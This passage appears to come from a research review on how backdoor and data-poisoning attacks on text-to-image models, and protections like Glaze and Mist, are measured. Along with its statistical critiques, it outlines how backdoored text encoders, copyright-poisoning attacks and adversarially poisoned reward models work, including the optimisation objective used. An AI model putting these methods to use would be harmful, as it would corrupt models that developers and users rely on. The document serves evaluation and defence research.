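A semantic drift score (SDS) of 0 means that the embedding's direction hasn't changed. Drift may or may not affect the picture, so the second step generates an image from each model with the same seed and asks an unmodified CLIP model how well each one matches the prompt:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}})$$

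A negative $\Delta s$ means that the backdoored model's image matches the prompt less well.

For the black-and-white attack, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a robot, with six phrases such as "grayscale photo" to make 120 prompts close to the target. They made another 120 prompts by combining the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo". They also made similar sets for a backdoor that blurs the picture and one whose target is a dog.

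| Target of the backdoor | Average drift near the target, relative to neutral prompts |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

These ratios show where the drift is concentrated but not how large it is. The neutral prompts hardly drifted, so even a small drift near the target could be many times larger than theirs.

The images give a better idea of the harm. For black-and-white prompts, CLIP similarity fell by as much as 0.10, which Chen and Zhu give as a 33.4% drop, while the change for neutral prompts was close to 0. The 33.4% applies to the worst-affected prompts, not the average one. A t-test comparing the two groups gave t = −3.61 (p < 0.001). If each group had one value for each of its 120 prompts, the averages differed by 3.61 × √(2/120) ≈ 0.47 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect.

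An average over general captions would barely show this. If 1% of the captions described black-and-white photos and CLIP similarity fell by the full 0.10 for each of them, the overall average would fall by 0.001, say from 0.300 to 0.299.

Chen and Zhu explain the damage by the way the attack trains the encoder. Training pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target's embedding, and at the same time tries to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The target's own embedding moves little, but the region around it gets distorted. Write $D=f_{\text{bd}}-f_{\text{clean}}$ for the drift and $c$ for the target. For a prompt a small step $\delta$ away from the target, the difference between its drift and the target's own is roughly

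$$D(c+\delta)-D(c)\approx J\,\delta$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes as the prompt moves away from the target. One test replaced a style phrase with a similar one and compared the resulting change in drift with the original distance between the two prompts. The drift was more sensitive near the black-and-white target than among neutral prompts, and this sensitivity was concentrated in fewer directions. A possible explanation is that styles are fragile because many prompts share the same style directions. However, the evidence covers two styles and one kind of animal, which is a small basis for a general rule about styles and objects.

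For the dog backdoor, CLIP scores did not differ significantly between dog prompts and neutral ones (t = 0.21, p = 0.83), but Chen and Zhu see targeted damage in the worst cases. At the 10th percentile, dog prompts lost 0.0185 and neutral prompts lost 0.0126, and at the 5th percentile the losses were 0.0261 and 0.0229. At the 1st percentile, however, neutral prompts lost slightly more (0.0423 against 0.0415). With about 120 prompts in each group, the 5th percentile depends on about six of them, so these differences are weak evidence that the backdoor especially damaged dog prompts.

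The type of attack also matters. Chen and Zhu found a drop for cat prompts after they reproduced Nightshade with 100 mislabelled pet photos. After a textual-inversion backdoor with the black-and-white target, the two groups of prompts had nearly the same CLIP changes, apart from a few outliers. This makes sense because that attack trains only the embedding of one new word and leaves the encoder's other weights unchanged. Textual inversion came last on target CLIP score in the dog-to-cat test, but it may be one of the safer choices for an attacker who wants ordinary prompts to keep working.

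Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder on harmless captions, but they tested it only on general prompts. Testing it on the black-and-white prompts would show whether ordinary fine-tuning also worsens the results for those prompts. Their results cover only attacks on encoders, including an image encoder used for classification, and they leave attacks on the image-drawing network for later work.

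Chen and Zhu argue that a defence which only disables the trigger will leave the distorted region unchanged. The attack success rate would drop to the baseline, but people asking for black-and-white photos would still get colour ones.

### One number or several

A single score would make attacks easier to rank, but someone has to decide how much each part counts. Using the classifier's success rates, Rickrolling and EvilEdit change places depending on the formula:

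| Way of combining success and preservation | Rickrolling | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.5 | 61.2 |
| 70% success, 30% preservation | 68.4 | 51.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 10.4 | 51.7 |

The ranking reverses when success has a weight of about 58%. The right weight depends on what the attacker wants, so an experiment can't determine whether 50% or 70% is correct. Rickrolling better suits an attacker who wants every triggered prompt to produce a cat and doesn't care who notices.

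The weights could be learned from human ratings. Koo and colleagues tried this for ordinary generators by tuning a weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore on one set of prompts. The sum put 60% of pairs in the right order on that set, but the weights didn't carry over to another benchmark, where it got only 30% right. They describe this as worse than using either measure alone, though their table gives CLIPScore 15.6% on that benchmark and FID 86.7%. Their own measure, which builds the prompt into the Fréchet distance, did better on the nine recent generators, with 67% of pairs correct. Learning weights for attacks would be harder, because attackers don't share a goal the way people who rate ordinary pictures roughly do.

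Reporting average success and average preservation separately avoids having to weight them, but it doesn't show whether the same images did well on both. Suppose two attacks are meant to replace a requested dog with a cat. Half of the first attack's images show a cat in exactly the requested scene, and the other half are noise. Half of the second attack's images show a cat with nothing else from the prompt, and the other half show the requested dog in the requested scene. Both attacks have 50% success and 50% preservation, but only the first ever puts a cat in the requested scene, which is what an attacker trying to stay hidden wants.

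A joint success rate would distinguish the two attacks. It counts an image only if the target is present and at least, say, 80% of the other details remain, which gives 50% for the first attack and 0% for the second. The 80% threshold is also a choice, but readers can understand and change it, especially if the paper publishes the answers for each image. Lin and colleagues' procedure already produces those answers.

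Clean performance is measured on different prompts, so it can't be included in this joint rate and must be reported separately. Given Chen and Zhu's results, it needs at least two figures, one for general prompts and one for prompts about the target without the trigger. A study of the dog-to-cat backdoor would prompt both the attacked model and a clean model for ordinary dogs and ordinary cats, then report the difference between the models for each animal.

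## Poisoning meant to stop a model from learning a face or style

Owners of photos and artworks can use tools such as Glaze and Mist to add a protective perturbation, which is a barely visible change to the pixels. It is meant to stop a model fine-tuned on the images from reproducing the person or style. The usual threat is DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on about four photos of someone, each captioned with a rare word such as "sks". Prompts containing that word then produce new pictures of the person.

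The protection software searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most harm within a limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\delta_i|\le r\ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $x$ is the original picture. In AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, $L$ is the generator's error in estimating noise. PhotoGuard and Glaze instead make the compressed version of the picture resemble that of an unrelated image, and Mist combines both approaches. The limit $r$ is often between 4/255 and 16/255, so a colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can change by at most 4 to 16. Glaze instead limits the LPIPS between the original and altered pictures. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fine-tuned model links the rare word to the noise pattern because the pattern is easier to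 learn than the face.

### A bad picture or a picture of someone else

For this kind of poisoning, researchers count worse scores on the usual measures as success, but reducing image quality is a different success from removing the person's identity. Someone worried about fake photos needs the likeness to disappear, since a distorted picture can still embarrass them if people recognise the face. A sharp, attractive portrait of a stranger would be a complete success for them, although it would count as a failure on every quality score. An artist may be satisfied with poor quality alone, because few customers would buy a ruined imitation.

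Liu and colleagues measured both outcomes on photos of four people. Lower values mean stronger protection in both columns.

| Photos used for fine-tuning | Identity score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Protected with ASPL (a version of Anti-DreamBooth) | −0.67 | −0.52 |
| Protected with MetaCloak | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| Protected with MetaCloak, then blurred | −0.07 | −0.63 |

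ASPL and MetaCloak reduced the quality of the generated images by about the same amount, but ASPL removed much more of the likeness. Blurring the MetaCloak photos before fine-tuning brought the identity score back to about the unprotected level but made quality worse. A researcher who looked only at quality would conclude that blurring had strengthened the protection.

### The main measures

| Measure | What it calculates | Successful protection |
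|---|---|---|
| Face-identity similarity | Cosine similarity between a face encoder's embeddings of the generated image and of real photos of the person | Low |
| Face detection failure rate | Share of generated images in which a face detector finds no face | High |
| CLIP-IQAC | How much better the image fits "a good photo of a person" than "a bad photo of a person" | Low |
| BRISQUE | How far the image's pixel statistics depart from those of natural photos | High |
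| FID | Distance between the generated images and real ones, as sets | High |

Identity similarity and the face detection failure rate are best reported together, because if a researcher calculates similarity only where the detector finds a face, the average leaves out the most damaged images. Suppose a protection leaves 60 of 100 images without a detectable face, and the other 40 are as similar to the person as an unprotected model's images. The average similarity would then show no protection, although the failure rate is 60%.

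CLIP-IQAC values can make small differences look large. Liu and colleagues describe the measure as the difference between two CLIP scores, but published values such as −0.41 are too large to be differences between raw image-text cosines. Researchers probably convert the two scores to percentages with a softmax first. A value of −0.41 would then mean 29.5% for "good" and 70.5% for "bad". If the cosines are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, as is usual, they differ by only ln(70.5/29.5)/100 ≈ 0.009.

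### Eight protections, several winners

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight protections on 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photos, and 50 groups of paintings from WikiArt. They used DreamBooth to fine-tune a model on four protected pictures per person or group of paintings. The table gives the results for faces, averaged over four perturbation strengths. CLIP-IQA is a related quality score based on CLIP, and a lower score also means stronger protection.

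| Protection | FID | CLIP-IQA | CLIP-IQAC | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199.9 | 0.860 | 0.269 | 9.8 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 0.597 | −0.373 | 10.5 |
| Mist | 379.1 | 0.762 | −0.159 | 16.9 |
| SDS | 374.7 | 0.784 | −0.136 | 18.0 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 0.767 | −0.112 | 19.9 |
| SimAC | 362.5 | 0.526 | −0.406 | 12.8 |
| ASPL | 356.4 | 0.562 | −0.411 | 6.2 |
| AdvDM | 344.2 | 0.623 | −0.323 | 3.2 |
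| FSGM | 328.9 | 0.635 | −0.312 | −3.2 |

MetaCloak leads on FID, but is only 2 points ahead of Mist. SimAC leads on CLIP-IQA. According to the paper's text, SimAC also leads on CLIP-IQAC, but ASPL is ahead by 0.005. PhotoGuard, SDS and Mist lead on BRISQUE.

Ye and colleagues say the same three protections do best on PSNR, a measure of pixel error that falls as error rises. But in their results, these three have the highest PSNR of the eight protections (8.8 to 8.9, compared with 8.2 for SimAC and 9.2 for unprotected photos), which makes them the weakest by this measure. PSNR isn't very informative here anyway, since a new portrait in a new pose shouldn't match an old photo pixel by pixel.

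A more serious problem is that BRISQUE can improve when a protection damages the images. With AdvDM, ASPL and FSGM, the generated faces scored better than those from a model trained on unprotected photos, and the same happened with paintings for five of the eight protections. Yet CLIP-IQAC fell sharply for all of them. LIQE, a quality score trained on human ratings, fell from 2.92 to 1.03 for FSGM's faces, close to its minimum of 1. BRISQUE evidently doesn't detect some kinds of damage, so a protection could look useless or excellent depending on the kind it causes.

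The order also changes with the strength of the perturbation:

| Protection | FID at 4/255 | FID at 16/255 | CLIP-IQAC at 4/255 | CLIP-IQAC at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAC | 323.9 | 392.9 | −0.329 | −0.443 |
| MetaCloak | 274.5 | 448.9 | −0.116 | −0.523 |

By FID, SimAC falls from first place to seventh as the perturbation limit increases, and MetaCloak rises from sixth to first. This may be partly because perturbations with the same limit can differ in visibility. SimAC changed the photos more than MetaCloak did at 4/255 (LPIPS of 0.089 against 0.064), but less at 16/255 (0.389 against 0.444). At both limits, the more effective protection was also the more visible one, so a fairer test would compare protections at equal visibility.

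In the appendix to the comparison, the FID of 283.1 in the row labelled "Clean Avg" is exactly the average of the eight protections at 4/255, although the label suggests an unprotected baseline. MetaCloak at that strength raised the FID from 199.9 without protection to 274.5, but anyone who used 283.1 as the baseline would conclude that it had improved the images.

Although half of the study is about protecting people's identities, it includes no face-identity score. The closest measure is an appendix column that appears to give LIQE's probability that the scene shows a human, which does not show whether anyone would recognise the face. At 16/255 this probability is 0.88 for FSGM and 0.21 for Mist, even though FSGM's images have the lower LIQE quality score (1.00 against 1.50). FSGM seems to produce very poor images that still show a person, while Mist seems to produce somewhat better images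 in which the person is harder to find.

Results also varied a lot from person to person, which Ye and colleagues attribute mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training photos. Even without protection, people whose photos had worse BRISQUE scores tended to get worse generated portraits (a correlation of 0.615). Researchers should therefore compare each person's protected and unprotected results.

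### Why one face encoder isn't enough

Liu and colleagues combine two face encoders in their identity score, one from the InsightFace software library and a VGG network from another library, DeepFace:

$$\mathrm{IMS}=0.7\,s_{\text{InsightFace}}+0.3\,s_{\text{VGG}}$$

Each $s$ is the cosine similarity between generated and real photos. The weights were chosen because the blend gave "a more stable evaluation", but the paper doesn't report how much more stable it was.

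One of their experiments shows how the encoders can disagree. The team was trying to defeat the protections by adding a phrase about noise to the training captions, so that the model would link the noise to the phrase instead of to the person. They tested four phrases:

| Added phrase | InsightFace | VGG | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| "t@j noisy pattern" | 0.224 | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| "xjy image imperfection" | −0.122 | −0.151 | −0.131 |
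| "xjy visual interference" | −0.307 | −0.413 | −0.339 |
| "bhi noisy perturbation" | −0.547 | −0.369 | −0.494 |

Both encoders rank the same phrase first, but they rank different phrases last. The blended score puts the same phrase last as InsightFace does, and would unless InsightFace's weight fell below about 15%. A study that used only the VGG network would have reported a different order. Blending makes a result depend less on the quirks of one network, but it also hides differences like this one, so papers should publish both scores. Blending doesn't help if distorted faces cause the same errors in both encoders.

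The blended score's baseline is also puzzling. The unprotected model's portraits average −0.13, although they should resemble the person. After Liu and colleagues applied their full method for removing protections, the scores were between 0.09 and 0.38, higher than with photos that had never been protected, so the unprotected model's score is not a ceiling. The scale would be easier to interpret with the similarity between real photos of the same person, and between photos of different people, as reference points.

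### The protection that people ranked first

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, published human rankings alongside automatic scores. They tested protections against image editing, in which someone adds some noise to a picture and has the model redraw it. Their SDS methods use a shortcut that halves the computation. SDS(+) maximises the model's noise-estimation error, as AdvDM does, while SDS(−) minimises it, which makes the edited pictures blurry. SDST also pushes the compressed picture towards an unrelated one.

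The survey had 53 respondents, who ranked the protections by strength. First place earned 5 points and last place 1.

| Protection | Average points from people | FID after the mildest edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 62 |
| AdvDM | 2.03 | 252 |
| Mist | 3.19 | 347 |
| PhotoGuard | 3.23 | 342 |
| SDST | 3.56 | 295 |
| SDS(−) | 4.34 | 206 |

FID clearly separates protected from unprotected pictures, as people did, but it ranks people's favourite, SDS(−), last among the five protections. Across those five, the rank correlation between FID and people's judgements is −0.4. Five methods are too few to show that FID is generally misleading, but these results don't support using it to choose between protections. FID may be higher for the strange patterns that Mist and PhotoGuard leave in edited pictures than for blur, while people apparently considered blur the better protection.

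The result doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* tested several of the same methods on 101 concepts, mostly objects. For each concept, it taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 a new word. It then measured DINOv2 similarity and FID between the generated images and the clean originals, and the CLIP score between the generated images and their prompts.

| Training images | DINOv2 similarity | FID | CLIP score |
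|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.46 | 251 | 0.53 |
| SDS(−) | 0.31 | 311 | 0.48 |
| SDS(+) | 0.10 | 420 | 0.46 |

People rated SDS(−) the strongest protection against editing, but it was the second weakest of six here. Xue and colleagues also rated it weak against textual inversion. The protections ranked in the same order by DINOv2 and FID, apart from ties, while their CLIP scores were all between 0.46 and 0.50. The CLIP scores probably varied so little because a picture of a beach without the object still matches a prompt such as "a R* on the beach", where "R*" is the new word. DINOv2 is the more useful measure, but a low value could mean either a ruined picture or a good picture of the wrong object.

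Success also depends on the model and the fine-tuning method. Most protections made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no effect on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They also did almost nothing against Custom Diffusion, another personalisation method, when it used its standard cropping and rescaling.

### What artists and viewers regard as protection

*Glaze* (2023), the original paper on the tool, asked artists to rate on a five-level scale how well the tool had protected a style. The artist-rated protection success rate is the share of artists who chose "successful" or "very successful". The paper also reported a CLIP-based score, but noted that CLIP can't detect failed imitations when the failure is due to very low quality.

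Later that year, the Glaze developers stopped using CLIP to measure success. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, explain that CLIP still labels a very poor cubist painting "cubism", so it counts the imitation as successful when an artist would not. They also doubt FID and question whether people recruited online have the expertise to judge imitations of art. Professional artists could judge them, but hiring them may cost too much.

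Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, also rejected automatic scores but used online raters. Most artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the protection tools. The team argues that ordinary viewers' opinions matter too, because those viewers may be the artists' customers.

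In one study, raters compared two imitations of an artist, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art. If the protection had no effect, raters would choose the imitation from protected art 50% of the time. With Glaze, they still chose it about 30% of the time when nobody had tried to remove the protection. Adding noise to the protected art and upscaling it before fine-tuning raised the median across artists to 40%. Raters judged quality and style separately, and the results were very similar. The study covers only ten artists, and the protection worked much better for some than for others.

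The 30% for Glaze is a much worse result than its developers reported. In their evaluation, 6% of imitations from protected art succeeded and 4% of those from unprotected art failed. An imitation from protected art should win a comparison only if it succeeds or the other imitation fails, so Hönig and colleagues calculate that it should win at most 6% + 4% = 10% of the time. They think the results differ mainly because they used different fine-tuning software, but the raters and questions were also different.

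*CopyrightMeter* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed online raters to compare automatic measures with human judgement. Raters answered a separate question for each property, such as which image has less noise (for PSNR) or which better fits the artist's style (for FID and CLIP), and rated the imitation of style from 1 to 5. The style imitation rating is the one that matters for protection, because a measure can match raters' judgements of noise without predicting whether they see the artist's style. The study had to use a replica of Glaze because the original's code isn't public. In a direct comparison, imitations had an FID of 283 with the real tool and 182 with the replica, so ratings of the replica may underestimate Glaze's protection.

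## How a score can overstate an attack

An attack success rate can mislead even if the judge classifies every image correctly. Researchers may count only the best of many images, treat related images as independent, or choose favourable settings after seeing the results. They may also use a judge that shares a component with the attack, or report success at a step before the model generates any images. Researchers can do most of this honestly. It becomes gaming when they know that a choice inflates the score and hide it. Because honest and dishonest choices can produce identical scores, readers need checks that don't depend on knowing the researchers' motives.

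### One success among many images

Suppose each image independently has a chance $p$ of passing the judge. The chance that at least one of $k$ images passes is

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

Wang and colleagues' first-attack epoch requires only one of nine images to pass. If each image independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%. With 100 images, it would be 99.4%.

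The team tests nine images at every epoch for up to 100 epochs, so the attack can get as many as 900 attempts. If each image had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing and training never raised that chance, at least one would still pass in about 59% of runs. An unpoisoned model could succeed in the same way. To check for this, a researcher can train a model without the poison and give it the same prompt and number of attempts.

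Wang and colleagues state the nine-image rule openly and also report the share of 100 images that pass. If a paper gave only the best-of-nine rate, a reader could estimate the rate per image by reversing the formula:

$$p=1-(1-P)^{1/k}$$

A best-of-nine rate of 50% would then mean that about 7.4% of images pass, but only if every target is equally difficult. If an attack always worked for half the targets and never for the other half, the best-of-nine rate and the share of images that pass would both be 50%.

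Counting the best of many images is reasonable when the attacker needs only one. In the lawsuit scenario, Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to try various prompts and use the closest image. The useful figure is then the share of protected pictures for which at least one image passes within a stated number of attempts. The threshold also has to be stricter. If 1% of an unpoisoned model's images pass, the effect on a per-image success rate is small, but the chance that at least one of 100 images passes is 63%.

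The same method would exaggerate an attack on ordinary users. If a poisoned model puts a logo in 5% of its coffee pictures, someone who asks for one picture has a 5% chance of seeing the logo, not 37%. In an app that shows four pictures at once, the chance of at least one logo is 19%, which is a fair figure because the app's users do see four pictures at a time.

### Why 2,000 images can be worth only 29

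Images of the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 images for each of 20 targets are not 2,000 independent trials. The uncertainty in the average depends mainly on the number of targets.

To allow for this, a researcher can calculate the success rate $p_t$ for each of the $T$ targets and treat each rate as a single observation:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\bar p)^2,\qquad \text{95\% interval}=\bar p\pm c\,\frac{s}{\sqrt T}$$

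Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rates, and $c$ comes from the t-distribution. For 20 targets, $c$ is about 2.09.

Suppose an attack is tested on 20 targets, using 2,000 images in total. Its success rate is 0% for eight targets, 20% for four, 60% for four and 100% for the last four. The average is 36% and the standard deviation is 39.8 points, so the standard error is 39.8/√20 ≈ 8.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 55%. Treating all 2,000 images as independent would give an interval of 34% to 38%, but the average is only about as precise as an average from 29 independent images.

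Generating 1,000 images per target instead of 100 would barely reduce the standard error, because the differences between targets would remain. Testing 200 targets with ten images each would reduce it to about 2.9 points with the same total of 2,000 images. But adding targets is harder than adding images, because an attack like SilentBadDiffusion needs a newly trained model for each target, while generating another image from an existing model takes almost no compute.

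When the attack fails on nearly every target, this interval can extend below 0%. A bootstrap avoids this. The program draws 20 targets at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the images for each, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. If the attack succeeded on only one of the 20 targets, about 36% of the draws would leave that target out, so the interval would start at 0%.

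These calculations help show which differences in SilentBadDiffusion's results are meaningful. Wang and colleagues compared five versions of Stable Diffusion at a 10% poisoning ratio. The table gives the share of images that count as infringing.

| Targets | v1.1 | v1.2 | v1.3 | v1.4 | v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 8.57% | 13.43% | 30.95% | 32.85% | 31.43% |
| Midjourney | 18.14% | 32.52% | 44.62% | 47.61% | 45.47% |

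They conclude that stronger models are easier to attack, and connect the slight drop from v1.4 to v1.5 with earlier evidence that v1.5 is slightly less capable. If the rates for individual targets have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 9.5 points. In that case, the rises of 24 and 29 points from v1.1 to v1.4 are good evidence of a real difference, but the drops of 1.4 and 2.1 points from v1.4 to v1.5 could easily be chance.

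Testing both versions on the same targets can make a comparison more precise. The researcher subtracts one version's rate from the other's for each target, then calculates the interval from those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some targets being easier for both versions.

An interval over targets can also rule out chance as an explanation. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tests a defence against SilentBadDiffusion, reports an infringement rate of 59.3% for Pokémon targets at a 5% poisoning rate before the defence is applied. The original study reported 9.14%. Both studies used 20 targets and the same SSCD threshold. Even if every target's rate were either 0% or 100%, the standard error of the gap would be only about 13 points, so chance in which targets each team drew can't plausibly explain a gap of 50 points. Differences in training or in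 how the teams selected targets might, but Guo and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The average first-attack epochs were much closer, at 54.68 and 61.36, so this best-of-many measure showed little of the difference.

Published error margins can also be too small. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, poisoned 25 concepts at once and generated ten images for each. They report success rates such as 0.92 ± 0.02 and describe the margin as a standard deviation. The 0.02 can't be the standard deviation between concepts, because with ten images each, every concept's rate is a multiple of 0.1, and the smallest possible standard deviation for an average of 0.92 is 0.04. All 12 margins they give for Stable Diffusion 2.1 match the standard error for 250 independent images. If the team calculated them this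 way, the margins are too small unless all the concepts were about equally easy to poison. They also leave out any variation between training runs.

A researcher who tests only one target can't calculate an interval over targets. Lin and colleagues tested object replacement only by turning dogs into cats. More prompts would make the success rates for that pair more precise, but wouldn't show how well the attacks replace a bicycle with a horse.

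### Choices made after seeing the results

Reporting only the best of several runs inflates the score even if the attack stays the same. Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 7 points around a true average of 40%. The best of five runs will average about 48%. The researcher may leave out the other four because they believe those runs had technical problems. Reporting every run avoids this inflation, as does using some runs to choose settings and new ones to measure success.

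Repeating only a paper's highest success rate can also overstate an attack, even if the paper reports every result. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadReward that reaches success rates of "up to 96.88%". Duan and colleagues tested six attack goals on two generators with two training methods, and published all 24 success rates. They average 70.0%, and the lowest is 1.95%. The 96.88% occurs twice. In one of those cases, the attack was meant to make the generator draw eyeglasses when prompted for old people, which the clean generator already did 26.56% of the time.

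Reporting only the best of several settings can also overstate an attack. Wang and colleagues tried to improve SilentBadDiffusion by adding pieces of unprotected pictures, so that the model could practise reassembling pictures from their elements. Without these pieces, the infringement rates were 47.61% for Midjourney targets and 32.85% for Pokémon targets. With pieces from two, four and six pictures, the rates were 60.86%, 70.24% and 67.24% for Midjourney, and 60.29%, 64.29% and 66.29% for Pokémon. Adding the pieces clearly helped. The team suggests that six works best for Pokémon because the generator is less familiar with them, but the gap between four and six is only 2 or 3 points, too small to establish which is better for either collection. Reporting 70.24% as the attack's strength could overstate it, because the best setting would have been chosen on the same 20 targets used to measure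 it.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results carries a similar risk. Guo and colleagues compared three thresholds for detecting poison images, chose 0.35 because it gave the best balance of missed poison and false alarms, and reported its results on the same data. The inflation is probably small, because 0.35 did best in all six combinations of dataset and poisoning rate. Testing that threshold on new targets would show whether the inflation is small.

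Reporting only the best-scoring checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) can also overstate an attack's success. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 10% and a researcher tested each on 100 different images, the highest measured rate would average about 15%. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new images would remove this error. When no attack succeeded within 100 epochs, Guo and colleagues calculated the infringement rate from the best checkpoint. This is a cautious choice when evaluating a defence, because it makes the remaining infringement look worse.

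One of their results is still hard to explain. At a 5% poisoning rate on Midjourney targets, the average first-attack epoch with the defence is 100, which means no attack succeeded before the last epoch. Yet 16.9% of the images count as infringing. At that rate, a batch of nine would contain at least one infringing image 81% of the time, so some attacks should have succeeded earlier.

The choice of prompts can also make an attack look strong. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the patch attack BiBadDiff had a success rate of only 34.1%, compared with 99.6% for the patch attack of Zhai and colleagues. Lin and colleagues suspect the reason is that their captions are more realistic than the simple template BiBadDiff's inventors used, but they haven't checked this by running that template on their own attacked model.

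Their other measurements suggest a different explanation, which is that the model attacked with BiBadDiff was bad at following ordinary captions too. On prompts without the trigger, GPT-4o found only 19.5% of the requested details in its images, compared with 84.5% for the other attack. Running both kinds of prompt through one model, as Shan and colleagues did for Nightshade, would separate the effect of the prompts from general damage to the model.

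Easy targets can inflate a score, just as easy prompts can, but choosing them isn't always wrong, because a real attacker would pick a picture that is easy to divide into recognisable elements, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their experiments drew targets at random, so the average may understate what a selective attacker could achieve. A study of selective attackers should state the selection rule before testing and report how many pictures satisfy it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the attack works on most pictures or only a few.

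### When the attack and the judge share an encoder

An attack may score well partly because its designers built it with the same encoder that is used to score it. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues train a backdoored text encoder to give triggered prompts the embedding that clean CLIP gives the target description, then use clean CLIP to score the generated images.

This overlap is weaker than it sounds because the attack changes only the text encoder. It can't adjust individual pixels to suit CLIP's image encoder, since Stable Diffusion still has to turn the embedding into a picture. The CLIP model that scores the images is also a smaller version than the one in Stable Diffusion. The overlap is closer in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which scores images with the same version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from.

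The two versions of CLIP can still share weaknesses, such as confusing which object has which colour, so the judge might miss a mistake that the text encoder caused. A judge unrelated to CLIP can check for such errors. For the attack that turned dogs into cats, Rickrolling had a success rate of 95.4% when judged by an ImageNet classifier and 96.8% when judged by GPT-4o. The attack's measured success on that target therefore doesn't depend on using CLIP as the judge, although telling cats from dogs is an easy test.

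In SilentBadDiffusion, Wang and colleagues use SSCD both to filter the poison images and to judge the final copies. The filter shouldn't raise the copies' scores, but it makes the poison images' low SSCD scores weak evidence of stealth, because it selected for them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every candidate image has a true similarity of 0.50 to the protected picture, but SSCD's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program keeps only images that score below 0.45. About one in six will pass. Their average score will be 0.42, although their true similarity is still 0.50, because the filter selects images whose scores are too low by chance.

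*CopyrightShield* provides evidence that poison can be detected even when the score for the whole image is low. The defence separates the elements in each training image and uses SSCD to compare them with the matching regions of an infringing output. It combines this with an estimate of how much each training image influenced the model. For Pokémon targets at a 10% poisoning rate, Guo and colleagues report that 76.8% of the flagged images were poison and the method found 59.6% of the poison. At those rates, with 842 clean images and about 94 poison images, it would find 56 poison images and wrongly flag 17 clean ones, or 2% of the clean images.

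The result is limited evidence against the attack's stealth. It shows that investigators can trace much of the poison after discovering an attack, but not that they would have spotted it beforehand. The method missed about 40% of the poison, and it starts from a generated copy and the phrases that trigger it, neither of which a company screening new training data would have yet.

Duan and colleagues separate the attack from its evaluation more carefully. Their attack exploits one image encoder, but the target counts as present in a generated image only if at least two of three other vision-language models detect it. The test prompts also come from different language models than the prompts in the poison. The three vision-language models could still make the same mistakes, so human ratings of a sample of the images would be a useful check.

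### Judges that tiny changes can mislead

Someone who knows an encoder's weights can alter an image so that people see almost no difference but the embedding moves a long way. Duan and colleagues start with an ordinary image $x_b$ and an image $x_t$ that contains the attacker's target. They then look for a new image $x$ that satisfies

$$\min_x\ \lVert g(x)-g(x_t)\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert x-x_b\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

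Here $g$ is the encoder, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value. The resulting image looks like $x_b$ to a person but has an embedding closer to that of $x_t$. With a limit of 8/255, three people judged 120 pairs containing such images, and their combined verdict was that only one pair was suspicious.

The team used these images to poison a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of images to predict which image they would prefer. Developers use reward models to fine-tune image generators, and researchers also use them to score image quality. When 2% of the training pairs were poisoned, a CLIP-based reward model rated bloody pictures of traffic accidents higher in 97.6% of comparisons, up from 25.8%. Anyone who used that model to score images would give the attacker's images high scores.

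Models that describe images or answer questions about them have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues altered images so that three open captioning models described the wrong subject, such as a cat instead of a statue. With changes of up to 16/255, this worked for 71–93% of images, depending on the model and the image collection. Rewording the question is not a reliable safeguard, because the false captions stayed about as close to the attacker's intended subject under five different instructions, including one to describe only what was visible.

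Both studies show that attackers can mislead learned judges, but neither shows that published success rates for poisoned generators are false. The attackers in these studies altered pixels in training images, which they control directly. The generator itself would have to produce misleading patterns for a judge of generated images to be misled. That could happen by accident if researchers trained an attack to maximise the judge's score, but a high score alone doesn't show that it has happened.

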